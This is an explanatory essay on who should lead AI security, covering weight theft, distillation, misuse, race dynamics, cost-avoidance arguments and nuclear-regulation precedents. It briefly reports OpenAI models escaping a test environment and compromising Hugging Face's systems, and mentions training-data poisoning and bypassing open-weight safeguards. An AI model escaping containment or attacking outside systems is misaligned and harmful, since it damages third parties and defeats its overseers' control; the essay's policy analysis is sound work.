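# Who should secure AI while the industry is young: the responsibilities of governments and large firms

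## What has to be secured in AI, and why call the industry young?

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to steal, corrupt or misuse them, and protecting everyone else from attacks that those systems carry out or make easier. Private companies build the most capable systems and mostly decide for themselves how well to guard them. One proposal for changing this is that governments and the largest companies should lead on security while the industry is still forming. How sound that proposal is depends on which kind of security is meant, what a leader would have to do, and whether an industry with some very large companies in it can fairly be called "young".

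### Weights, developers and attackers

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model performs well. The weights number in the billions, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training a model costs far more than running it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research and development behind model weights at billions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights therefore gets much of the value of that investment and can use the model on private machines, where the developer cannot see what happens.

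OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and let customers use the models only through servers the companies control. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a recent example. Publishing the weights makes a model cheaper to use and easier to adapt, but it also removes the developer's control over it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that users can bypass such a model's safeguards, which makes the safeguards "effectively meaningless". A joint report found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

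A frontier developer is a company that trains models at least as capable as the best then available. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, adds that such models pose elevated risks if someone misuses, steals or compromises them. Because the definition is relative, a company that led the field two years ago and has released nothing since is no longer a frontier developer, even though its old model is as capable as ever.

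The most dangerous opponent these companies face is the state attacker, meaning a government's intelligence or military hacking service, or a group working for one. In August 2026, for example, the US National Security Agency and the FBI warned about QTFY, a China-linked group that targets military systems and critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026). State attackers have more money and patience than ordinary criminals. Gekker and colleagues write that they share tools and coordinate across campaigns in pursuit of long-term aims, while defenders often work in isolation. RAND's five security levels grade protection by the attacker it can stop, with the best-resourced states at the top.

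### Three different tasks

The word "security" covers at least three jobs in AI, and a company can do one well and another badly.

One job is to protect models and research secrets from theft and tampering. The developer is the victim, and the thief may be an outsider or an employee. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. He had stolen thousands of pages of confidential material on AI for the benefit of China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Such documents can be valuable to a rival even without the model's weights, because they may show how to build the next model. Tampering is less noticeable than theft. An attacker might, for instance, slip material into the training data so that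 the finished model misbehaves under particular conditions.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, is a borderline case of what has to be secured. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (fragments of text) from US frontier models since 2024. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so protecting them better doesn't prevent distillation. The developer has to monitor how its customers use their accounts.

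A second job is to keep people from using models to attack others. Here the attacker is a customer, or anyone who holds a copy of the weights, and the victim is a third party. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. That wording does not mean that anyone built a weapon. Anthropic could find and close the accounts because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees.

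The remaining job is to secure the developer's own AI agents, which may damage outside systems. Agents are models that carry out many steps on their own, such as writing and running code. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised another company's production systems (Monroy, 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*). The company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models, announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not reveal that its own models were responsible until days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

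These tasks call for different measures. Protecting the weights from theft does not stop a paying customer from asking the model for help with an attack. A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to guard them from thieves, but it makes misuse much harder to prevent, because it cannot close the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer.

AI safety is broader than any of this because it covers every harm that an AI system might do, including unintended harm. Gekker and colleagues distinguish safety, which deals with unintentional harm from failures and errors, from security, which deals with deliberate threats from adversaries. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose because it was poorly trained, that is a safety problem. If it does so because someone corrupted the training data, it is also a security problem. The agent incidents don't fit this division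 well because they need not involve an outside adversary. Even so, Gekker and colleagues count the containment of potentially malicious agents as part of AI security. This seems reasonable, because the work consists of familiar security measures such as isolation and limits on access, and because the affected company has suffered a break-in whatever the cause.

### In what sense the industry is young

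The AI industry is young in the sense that it lacks the shared experience older industries draw on when they decide how much protection is enough. The label describes its age poorly, because researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, and Microsoft dates from 1975 and Google from 1998.

A handful of companies do the leading work in AI. At the end of September 2026, the congressman Ro Khanna asked five American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain access to their weights, as Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Very few companies build large airliners too, so having few leaders doesn't by itself make an industry young. AI is young because it lacks the decades of common practice that aircraft makers have. Each developer's habits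 make up a large part of what the industry does, and nobody has had time to learn which habits work.

AI developers still differ in their security practices. Mitch and colleagues compared the security frameworks that leading developers had published by 2025. The companies differed in how they assessed a model's abilities, at what point they would add protection, and what protection they would add. The frameworks also drew on different outside guidance, from US government standards to those of the accounting profession. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues still saw no agreed standards for AI security. Some of them disclose that they sell AI security services and stand to gain from new standards, so their sense of urgency deserves some caution. However, there is also a gap among buyers of AI. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey that they cite, 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect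 cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37 per cent had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them.

There is also little history from which to estimate the risk. Regulators and insurers normally start by counting past failures and adding up their costs. Mitch and colleagues observed in 2025 that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, offered little precedent for how a private company's security lapse might seriously harm society. The events of 2026 added only a little to the record. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Justice Department called the Ding conviction the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China, and Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights are known. But public reports capture only a fraction of the attacks on valuable targets, according to Gekker and colleagues, and companies may keep quiet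 about incidents that would hurt their reputation, so outsiders cannot tell whether theft of weights is rare or just hard to detect.

The public bodies that might check the companies' work are still being built. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had achieved some success "even on a low budget", and asked the government to give CAISI money and staff. CSET also thought that the Department of Homeland Security, a natural choice to prepare for AI emergencies, first needed more expertise in AI. Early in 2026, Gekker and colleagues could find no US government office responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to attacks on AI companies. In late September 2026, President Trump said that technology leaders had accepted standards, but these were voluntary rather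 than binding.

Finally, the products change faster than rules usually do. About a decade ago, AI security mostly meant studying inputs that fool a classifier, such as a doctored picture that an image recognition program mislabels. The focus began to shift to general-purpose language models with GPT-3 in 2020, and six years later the field has to deal with agents that run code and manage infrastructure. By contrast, an independent review of the US security programme for chemical plants, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that officials had not reviewed or updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, which is longer than the time since GPT-3.

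### Young, but no longer small

The leading AI firms are large, even though the industry is young. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, three of the five companies on Khanna's list, are publicly traded or belong to groups that are, and ordinary start-ups do not spend billions of dollars developing a model. Mitch and colleagues report the argument that many frontier developers have enough money and expertise to secure their systems without government help. That argument is persuasive for ordinary protection, because a company that can pay to train a frontier model can also pay to control who has access to it. It is weaker where a developer faces a state attacker, because the information the developer needs may be classified and therefore impossible to buy. The industry's youth is thus a reason to expect gaps in knowledge and institutions, but a poor excuse for neglecting well-understood precautions.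 Many smaller developers, by contrast, lack both the money and the experience.

Cloud companies and chip makers matter as well as developers. Cloud companies own many of the data centres in which developers train and run their models, so they can see attacks that a developer might miss. CSET notes, for example, that Microsoft works with OpenAI to monitor attack activity. Chip makers matter because some protections have to be in the hardware. One is confidential computing, which shields the weights inside a sealed part of the processor while the model is running. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among all their priorities. Some companies have more than one of these roles, and Google has all three. A statute would need a numerical threshold, such as the computing power behind a model, to say which firms are large, but the argument about leadership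 depends more on what a firm controls.

### Four ways to take the lead

Taking the lead on security can mean paying for it, carrying it out, setting the standard, or checking that firms meet the standard. A government pays when it subsidises a secure data centre or gives tax relief for security spending. Carrying security out means employing the engineers who restrict access and watch for intruders. Whoever sets the standard decides what protection is adequate, and whoever checks firms tests or audits their security, ideally with some power to act if it falls short.

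Different parties can hold these roles at the same time. In the American electricity industry, a body of grid operators, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, wrote the security standards. Compliance was voluntary at first, and some companies did not fully comply. The federal government later approved the standards and made them mandatory, as Mitch and colleagues describe. Industry set the standards, the power companies carried them out, and the government gave the checks legal force, so it is hard to say which of them "led".

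The same division is possible in AI and already exists to some extent. According to CSET, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, while Anthropic builds and runs the models. Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to govern frontier security, from binding federal standards to self-regulation with government support, and in all four the developers do most of the work. The options differ mainly in who writes the requirements and who can enforce them. So a company that sincerely calls for the government to take the lead may mean that it wants money and intelligence, while an official who uses the same words may mean inspections.

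## Why should governments and the largest firms go first?

Four arguments support having governments and the largest companies lead on AI security before the industry matures. Security failures at an AI developer can harm people outside the company. Competition discourages any one developer from spending more on security than its rivals. Some organisations can prevent a given harm far more cheaply than others. And some protections take years to build, so a country that waits until it fully understands the danger may get them too late. Each argument has a serious reply, and the four arguments support different kinds of leadership. For example, the argument about harm to outsiders is mostly about who should pay or set the standard, while the argument about cost is mostly about who should do the work.

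### Harm to people outside the company

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than the firm that caused it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. The buyer can choose another make next time, but pedestrians have no such influence, so the manufacturer has less reason to protect them than society would like.

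If a criminal group uses a stolen AI model to break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. The developer may even escape damage to its reputation, since, as Brundage points out in *Why Security Comes First* (January 2025), the theft may never come to light. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to rare disasters that would cost more than that.

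A model from the economics of computer security gives an idea of how far a firm's choice can fall short. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect information if it cares only about its own costs. The answer depends on the chance that an attack would succeed without further spending (v), the loss if it does succeed (L), and how quickly spending reduces that chance (a). In one version of the model, a firm that spends z reduces the chance of a successful attack to

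v / (az + 1).

The first dollars help most, and each later dollar helps a little less. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. This happens when az + 1 equals the square root of v × a × L, so the best amount to spend is

z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a.

Suppose a developer is certain to be attacked, and the attack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding (v = 0.5). Let a be 0.1 per million dollars, so the first $10 million of spending halves the risk. A successful attack would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. These numbers are all invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

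| | Developer counts only its own loss | Developer counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending on security | $61 million | $214 million |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Expected loss to the developer | $71 million | $22 million |
| Expected loss to others | $636 million | $201 million |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $768 million | $437 million |

A developer that counts only its own losses has no reason to spend more than about $61 million on security. The next $153 million would save the developer only about $48 million, although it would save outsiders an expected $435 million.

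The formula fits state attacks much less well. Gordon and Loeb assume that even a small sum reduces the risk and that extra security has no fixed costs. They also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, so the $9 billion in the example may already be too large for the model. Small sums help against ordinary criminals, who may move on to an easier target, but a state attacker can keep looking for another way in. For example, if a company restricts access to its servers but does not vet its staff, the attacker can recruit an employee, and the money spent on securing the servers may have bought very little protection.

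Suppose, in a different example, that the risk stays at 50 per cent until the developer has spent $1 billion on a complete set of protections, and then drops to 5 per cent. The complete set would save the developer an expected $450 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer buys none of it. The expected saving for society as a whole is $4.5 billion. A government subsidy of $100 million would change nothing, because the developer would need more than $550 million to make the purchase worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb similarly found, in a version of their model where highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect, that a firm may do best to spend nothing on its most vulnerable information. If state attackers are the main concern, then, a government has to pay for a large part of the protection or require it.

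However, AI companies already have strong reasons to guard their property. Mitch and colleagues report the argument that the market and concern for their reputations push companies to do so, and that the companies' published security frameworks are a step towards industry norms. The worked example partly supports this view, since the developer reduces the risk from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent purely in its own interest. How much more it ought to do depends on the harm to others, which nobody has measured. If that harm were $1 billion instead of $9 billion, the best spending for society would be $90 million, and the developer's $61 million would fall less far short. Too few thefts of weights are known for either side to show which figure is more realistic. The argument is weaker for state attackers, because a developer's interest in its own property may not justify spending enough to get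 any useful protection against them.

### Races between developers

Competition can lead a developer to spend less on security than it would like. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a race in which every developer would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If one developer cuts its spending on safety and security to move faster, it improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to make the same cut. Once they have all done so, their positions in the race are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their systems are riskier.

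This is a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperation here has a narrow meaning. The developers would keep up an acceptable level of spending on safety and security, and could go on competing to build better models. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

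- the developers trust one another;
- they all gain a great deal if everyone cooperates;
- a developer that cooperates alone does not lose much;
- a developer that cheats does not gain much;
- they all lose a great deal if everyone cheats.

Trust between AI developers is particularly hard to achieve in security, because a developer cannot easily see how well a rival guards its weights, and a rival that published the details would help attackers. An independent body that inspects all developers could create some of that trust, and penalties could reduce the gain from cheating.

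Brundage applies the same reasoning to security. A company that pushes hard on security by itself could slow its own research and products and give its competitors an advantage. He therefore wants developers to improve their security in a coordinated way, so that none falls behind by moving first. This is a problem for the idea that the largest firms should go first, if that means one of them should volunteer. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large. When several large developers are close together, however, the argument favours a standard that applies to all of them at once. An industry body could write such a standard, but it would need a way to hold members to it when the race became close.

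There is little direct evidence of a race to the bottom on security. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading developers who described a lax approach to safety and security and attributed it to a desire not to slow progress. This testimony is useful, but it comes from people who left. Mitch and colleagues also cite Brundage and the 2019 paper when they describe the pressure to cut corners, so the three works should not count as independent support for the claim.

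One good reason for doubt, which Askell and colleagues raise themselves, is that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters a market later can benefit from the leader's research and knows more about what customers want and what the rules will be. Some of the studies they cite found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that holds in AI, developers have less reason to sacrifice security for speed. Askell and colleagues accept this and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

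Askell and colleagues consider why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market quickly, have not raced to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. That supports intervention in AI, but only if it works. They warn that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase the risk to the public, and that AI companies can relocate fairly easily. A national standard would also leave out foreign rivals, so an American one could end the race among American developers and still leave them racing against Chinese ones.

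### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Another way to assign duties is to ask who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law in *The Costs of Accidents*. As the Federalist Society, an American legal organisation, summarises it, the party that can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should sometimes pay for doing so. Lawyers call that party the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to minimise the combined costs of accidents, of avoiding them, of spreading the losses and of running the legal system. Calabresi was writing about liability, but the same reasoning can guide duties that a government sets in advance.

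The Biden administration used similar reasoning in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). It argued that individuals, small businesses and local governments carried too much of the burden of cybersecurity, given their limited resources and other priorities, and that one person's click on a suspicious link should not affect national security. The administration proposed to "ask more of the most capable and best-positioned actors" in government and business. Owners and operators of important systems would be responsible for protecting them, as would the companies that supply the technology. The government would protect its own systems, make sure that private organisations protected theirs, and do what only a state can properly do, such as gathering intelligence, enforcing the law and disrupting attackers.

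In AI, which party can reduce a risk at the lowest cost depends on the task. The developer can usually restrict access to the weights at lower cost than anyone else, because it decides which employees and machines may use them. It can also close the account of a customer who uses a hosted model to plan attacks. Otherwise, every possible victim would have to prepare separately for whatever that customer might do. A developer is much less able to find out which foreign agency is planning to steal from it, or to punish that agency for trying. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can reduce its vulnerability but not the likelihood of an attack. Governments can sometimes reduce that likelihood, for example through arrests or sanctions. The capacity argument therefore implies that large developers and their suppliers should do most of the daily work, while the state should handle intelligence and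 deterrence.

Somebody has to work out which party can secure AI at the lowest cost, but most of the relevant knowledge is in industry. According to an essay in a Just Security symposium on AI governance, academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry was responsible for all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The essay also notes that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, while Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Askell and colleagues observe that officials who cannot judge how risky a system is may demand too much or too little. They add that developers also struggle to measure the risks of their own systems and may be overconfident about them. Companies' better knowledge of the technology is a good reason to let them design the protection,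 but a weaker reason to let them decide how much protection other people need.

A government may also be unready to go first, even if it is well placed in theory. According to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, the Biden administration had barely begun to act on the regulatory part of its cyber strategy by 2024. The Trump administration changed direction with a new strategy in March 2026. It calls existing cyber regulation a "costly checklist", as quoted in the law firm Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), and puts no direct obligations on businesses, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). The administration instead promised to "unleash" private companies by giving them incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive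 Cyber, AI Race* (2026). RUSI adds that the new strategy makes no particular agency responsible for the actions it calls for.

Staffing is a problem too. *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, warns that staff losses at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian agency for this work, and delays to rules on reporting cyber incidents could weaken basic defences over the medium to long term. A shortage of officials is a reason to hire more of them, since it does not make companies any better at espionage or diplomacy. Until then, though, giving a duty to an unready agency may mean that nobody carries it out.

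### What takes years to build

Brundage argues that security work is urgent because it takes so long. He thinks researchers may be able to automate much AI safety work, with one generation of models helping to make the next safer, but security depends more on physical things. Designing secure chips, building secure data centres and obtaining security clearances all take longer than the gap between model generations. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model to start this work will therefore have to protect that model, and probably its successor, with the security already in place.

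In January 2025, independent experts believed that even with serious effort, the leading developers were years away from withstanding well-resourced attacks by countries such as China and Russia. Brundage hoped the experts were wrong, as people had been in 2020 when they said COVID vaccines would take many years, but he admitted he had no very solid basis for this hope. He also argued that security has to come before other kinds of AI policy, because a regulator doesn't know whom to regulate if anyone can steal a model and run it elsewhere.

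The timing argument is stronger because a government can amend a bad rule but cannot retrieve every copy of a stolen file. Askell and colleagues add that if one developer suddenly gets far ahead of the rest, lawsuits and lost customers may come too late to influence its behaviour, which makes precautions taken beforehand more important.

This general problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it about half a century ago. As the Just Security symposium essay explains, a technology is easy to control when it is new, but people know too little about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Supporters of early action tend to stress the difficulty of acting late, but rules written early, when little is known, can lock in the wrong standard. A government that wrote AI security rules ten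 years ago would probably have included little about agents that run code, and companies might still be following those rules today.

Collingridge thought it more promising to keep decisions about technology flexible or reversible than to try to predict every harm. The symposium essay points out a risk in this approach, which is that some harms occur before anyone can reverse the decision that allowed them. His advice suggests treating rules and buildings differently in AI security. Governments can review detailed technical requirements often and let them expire. Secure buildings and special hardware are slow to build and expensive to change, so whether to start on them early depends on how likely the need is to last. The need to stop foreign intelligence services from copying model weights seems likely to outlast any particular list of technical controls, so there is a reasonable case for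 starting on the physical work before settling the detailed rules.

### Should industry lead instead?

Critics of government leadership also say that officials are too slow. Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues this in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (2026). She relies on the history of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, according to the company, can find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered. Anthropic chose not to release the model widely. Instead, it gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers did.

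At first the partners could not share their findings, a restriction they had requested because they feared disclosure would show adversaries where to attack. By May 2026 Anthropic had concluded that secrecy was more dangerous than sharing, and it allowed partners to pass the findings to regulators, open-source software maintainers and the public. Tews argues that a federal agency could not have changed course so quickly, because cybersecurity threats develop in hours and rules take far longer. She wants government to be a "fast-follow partner" that learns from industry and then turns good practice into standards.

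Her argument is convincing for finding and repairing flaws, where days matter and the companies have the necessary tools. It applies much less to vetting staff or building secure data centres, which take years whoever is in charge. Glasswing is also only one example, and it is ambiguous because Anthropic corrected the secrecy rule quickly, but the rule was part of its own programme.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article from April 2026, draws the opposite lesson from the same model. It accepts that Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back appears reasonable, but objects that Anthropic alone made it. No regulator could have demanded that decision, and no government could have stopped a wide release. The next developer might decide differently, or might publish its model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Anthropic's good intentions also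 did not fully protect Mythos, since reports soon emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to it.

Existing law does little to change this, according to an article in Just Security. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither law lets a regulator halt a release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks, but it does not specify by how much. The article recommends that regulators be able to test a model before its general release and pause the release if the risk is unacceptable.

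That proposal also has a gap, because the regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model widely available and would not oversee training or internal testing. Thieves can steal a model that its developer has never released, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment. Controlling releases would do more to prevent misuse by customers than to prevent theft or escapes. It would also require regulators who could judge the tests, which brings back the problem of expertise.

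The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Tews accepts that government should set minimum requirements to prevent the worst outcomes and fill gaps that industry "cannot or will not address". She also approves of CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Just Security would leave developers free to train and improve their models. Neither wants officials to run a developer's day-to-day security.

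They disagree mainly about who decides when a company's precautions are inadequate, and about whether standards should wait for industry practice. Tews thinks standards should wait, which would work well if existing practice were roughly as good as it ought to be. But if competition or indifference to outsiders has kept security spending too low, a standard based on current practice will be too low as well. Letting the largest companies define good practice also carries some risk. The Just Security symposium essay suggests that they call for regulation partly in the hope that friendly rules will raise their competitors' costs. For familiar precautions, such as restricting access and checking staff, governments can draw on experience from outside AI and need not wait for the developers. Tews's advice to learn from practice first is more persuasive for the control of autonomous agents, where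 there is much less experience to draw on.

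## What happened in industries where the state led on security from the start?

The US government has led on security in nuclear power, defence contracting, chemical plants and early genetic engineering. It also tried to lead on encryption in the 1990s, and then largely gave up. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes and found that the federal government tends to take charge where a failure could endanger national security or the public, or where the secrets are its own. Firms were more likely to organise themselves where one careless company could harm the rest, as on the electricity grid or in payment cards.

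We cannot tell from these cases which arrangement works best. Mitch and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion about which kind of regime gives the strongest security, because so little is public about the regulated firms' security. Outsiders can usually find out who wrote the rules and sometimes whether firms followed them, but rarely how many attacks the rules prevented. Nuclear power has an unusually full public record, so it gets the most space here.

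### From state monopoly to private reactors

The two main security hazards of nuclear power are sabotage that could release radioactive material and theft of material for use in a weapon. After the Second World War, the US government dealt with both by keeping the technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private commercial use of atomic energy, restricted technical information and put a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010).

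The monopoly lasted eight years. Officials gave it up mainly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and required the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards.

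The government paid to attract companies. From 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidised some of their research and lent them fuel free of charge for seven years. The companies paid to build the plants and covered most of the running costs, while the government continued to own the fuel. By 1962 six sizeable reactors had begun operating, two of them without subsidy.

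Promotion and protection soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved construction in August by three to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before it received an operating licence. When the governor of Michigan asked for the experts' report, the AEC refused.

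Walker and Wellock describe an AEC staff that drew on the best science available and judged each design separately because nobody knew enough to write universal standards. But officials more readily assumed that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build reactors. Congressional staff considered splitting the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between separate agencies, but advised against it mainly because qualified regulators would be hard to recruit. Congress waited until 1974 to create a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A government that promotes AI, uses it for defence and regulates its security would face a similar conflict, and a shortage of experts would again be a tempting reason to accept it.

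### A limit on what an accident can cost the owner

Companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more. In 1957 General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a power station unless the government helped. That year's Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage from a reactor accident.

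The nuclear industry now provides the accident cover for large reactors itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and shared payments total about $16.3 billion per accident. The owners' liability stops there, and Congress would have to approve any further compensation.

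Supporters say the scheme guarantees victims a source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call it a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. A similar accident at three reactors on one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion.

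Under Price-Anderson, all reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, so each has a financial reason to care about the worst-run plant. That incentive would be attractive in AI, but only a handful of frontier developers could share a loss, and the harm from a stolen model would be harder to trace than a radiation leak. A liability cap also makes the externality problem worse, since a company has no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit. Congress accepted that drawback because companies were threatening to leave the field. AI developers are already spending billions of dollars without a cap, so the case for offering them one is weaker.

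### Which attackers a plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to defend against a "design basis threat" rather than every possible attack. This threat describes the attackers that a plant's security force must be able to repel, including their weapons and tactics. The details are secret, but the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) outlines them. Operators have to prepare for several groups attacking from different directions, attackers who are willing to die, insiders who help them, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. Each operator then writes a security plan for its site and submits it to the NRC for approval.

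The NRC bases its security standard on the largest attacking force that private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against. The law generally limits these guards to weapons that civilians can buy. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued in a court brief that the standard should not depend on the abilities of a private security force. This objection is reasonable, because an attack that is too strong for the guards is no less dangerous to the public.

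Aircraft are the clearest example. Even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC decided that defending a plant against a hijacked airliner was beyond a private guard force, and relied on airport security and the armed forces instead. It also ordered operators to prepare for the large fires and explosions that a crash might cause. In 2009 it required designers of new reactors to show that a crash would not lead to a major release of radioactive material. It rejected proposals to make the owners of existing plants put up steel barriers. Protection against aircraft is easier to design into a new plant than to add to an old one, which supports the case for starting early on secure AI data centres.

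An older rule deals with attacks by enemy states. The AEC adopted it in 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967) exempts companies seeking a licence to build and operate a reactor from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC has kept the exemption and repeats it in the rules for its newer licensing process.

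These rules divide the work between the operator and the state. The operator pays for and provides the guards, barriers and staff checks needed to meet the design basis threat. The NRC sets the standard with help from the intelligence agencies and checks that operators meet it. The police and the armed forces are responsible for helping against any stronger threat.

The NRC has deliberately left vague where the plant operator's duty ends and the government's begins. When members of the public asked for an exact line, it replied that a fixed one was neither possible nor desirable. It expected guards to do their best to resist even an attack stronger than those they were required to plan for. The NRC also argued against replacing private guards with federal ones, because a plant would then have two groups of staff under different commands during an emergency.

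At least once every three years, the NRC tests each plant with a mock attack. It carried out 23 of these inspections in 2012 and found deficiencies during 11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (January 2014). In one exercise, the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete set of vital equipment. When an exercise reveals inadequate protection, the operator must promptly add security measures. These results are more informative than a certificate that a plant has the right paperwork, but they don't show how the guards would perform against real attackers. Critics also complained that the secret threat description left out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades.

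### What the nuclear model leaves out

If a government copied 10 CFR 50.13 into AI law, developers would not have to defend against the attackers that experts fear most. The exemption makes some sense for a nuclear plant, because a foreign military assault is hard to miss and the armed forces can respond to it. But a foreign intelligence service that wants model weights may use a stolen password or a bribed employee, as a criminal would. The theft may go unnoticed until the weights are gone, and even then the company may not know who took them.

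The design basis threat is more useful for AI because, like RAND's security levels, it is based on what attackers can do, regardless of who sent them. A regulator could require a developer to withstand, say, a skilled group of hackers with help from one employee, without knowing whether they worked for a state. If the government took responsibility for stronger attackers, it would have to help before a theft, for example by sharing intelligence or testing the company's defences.

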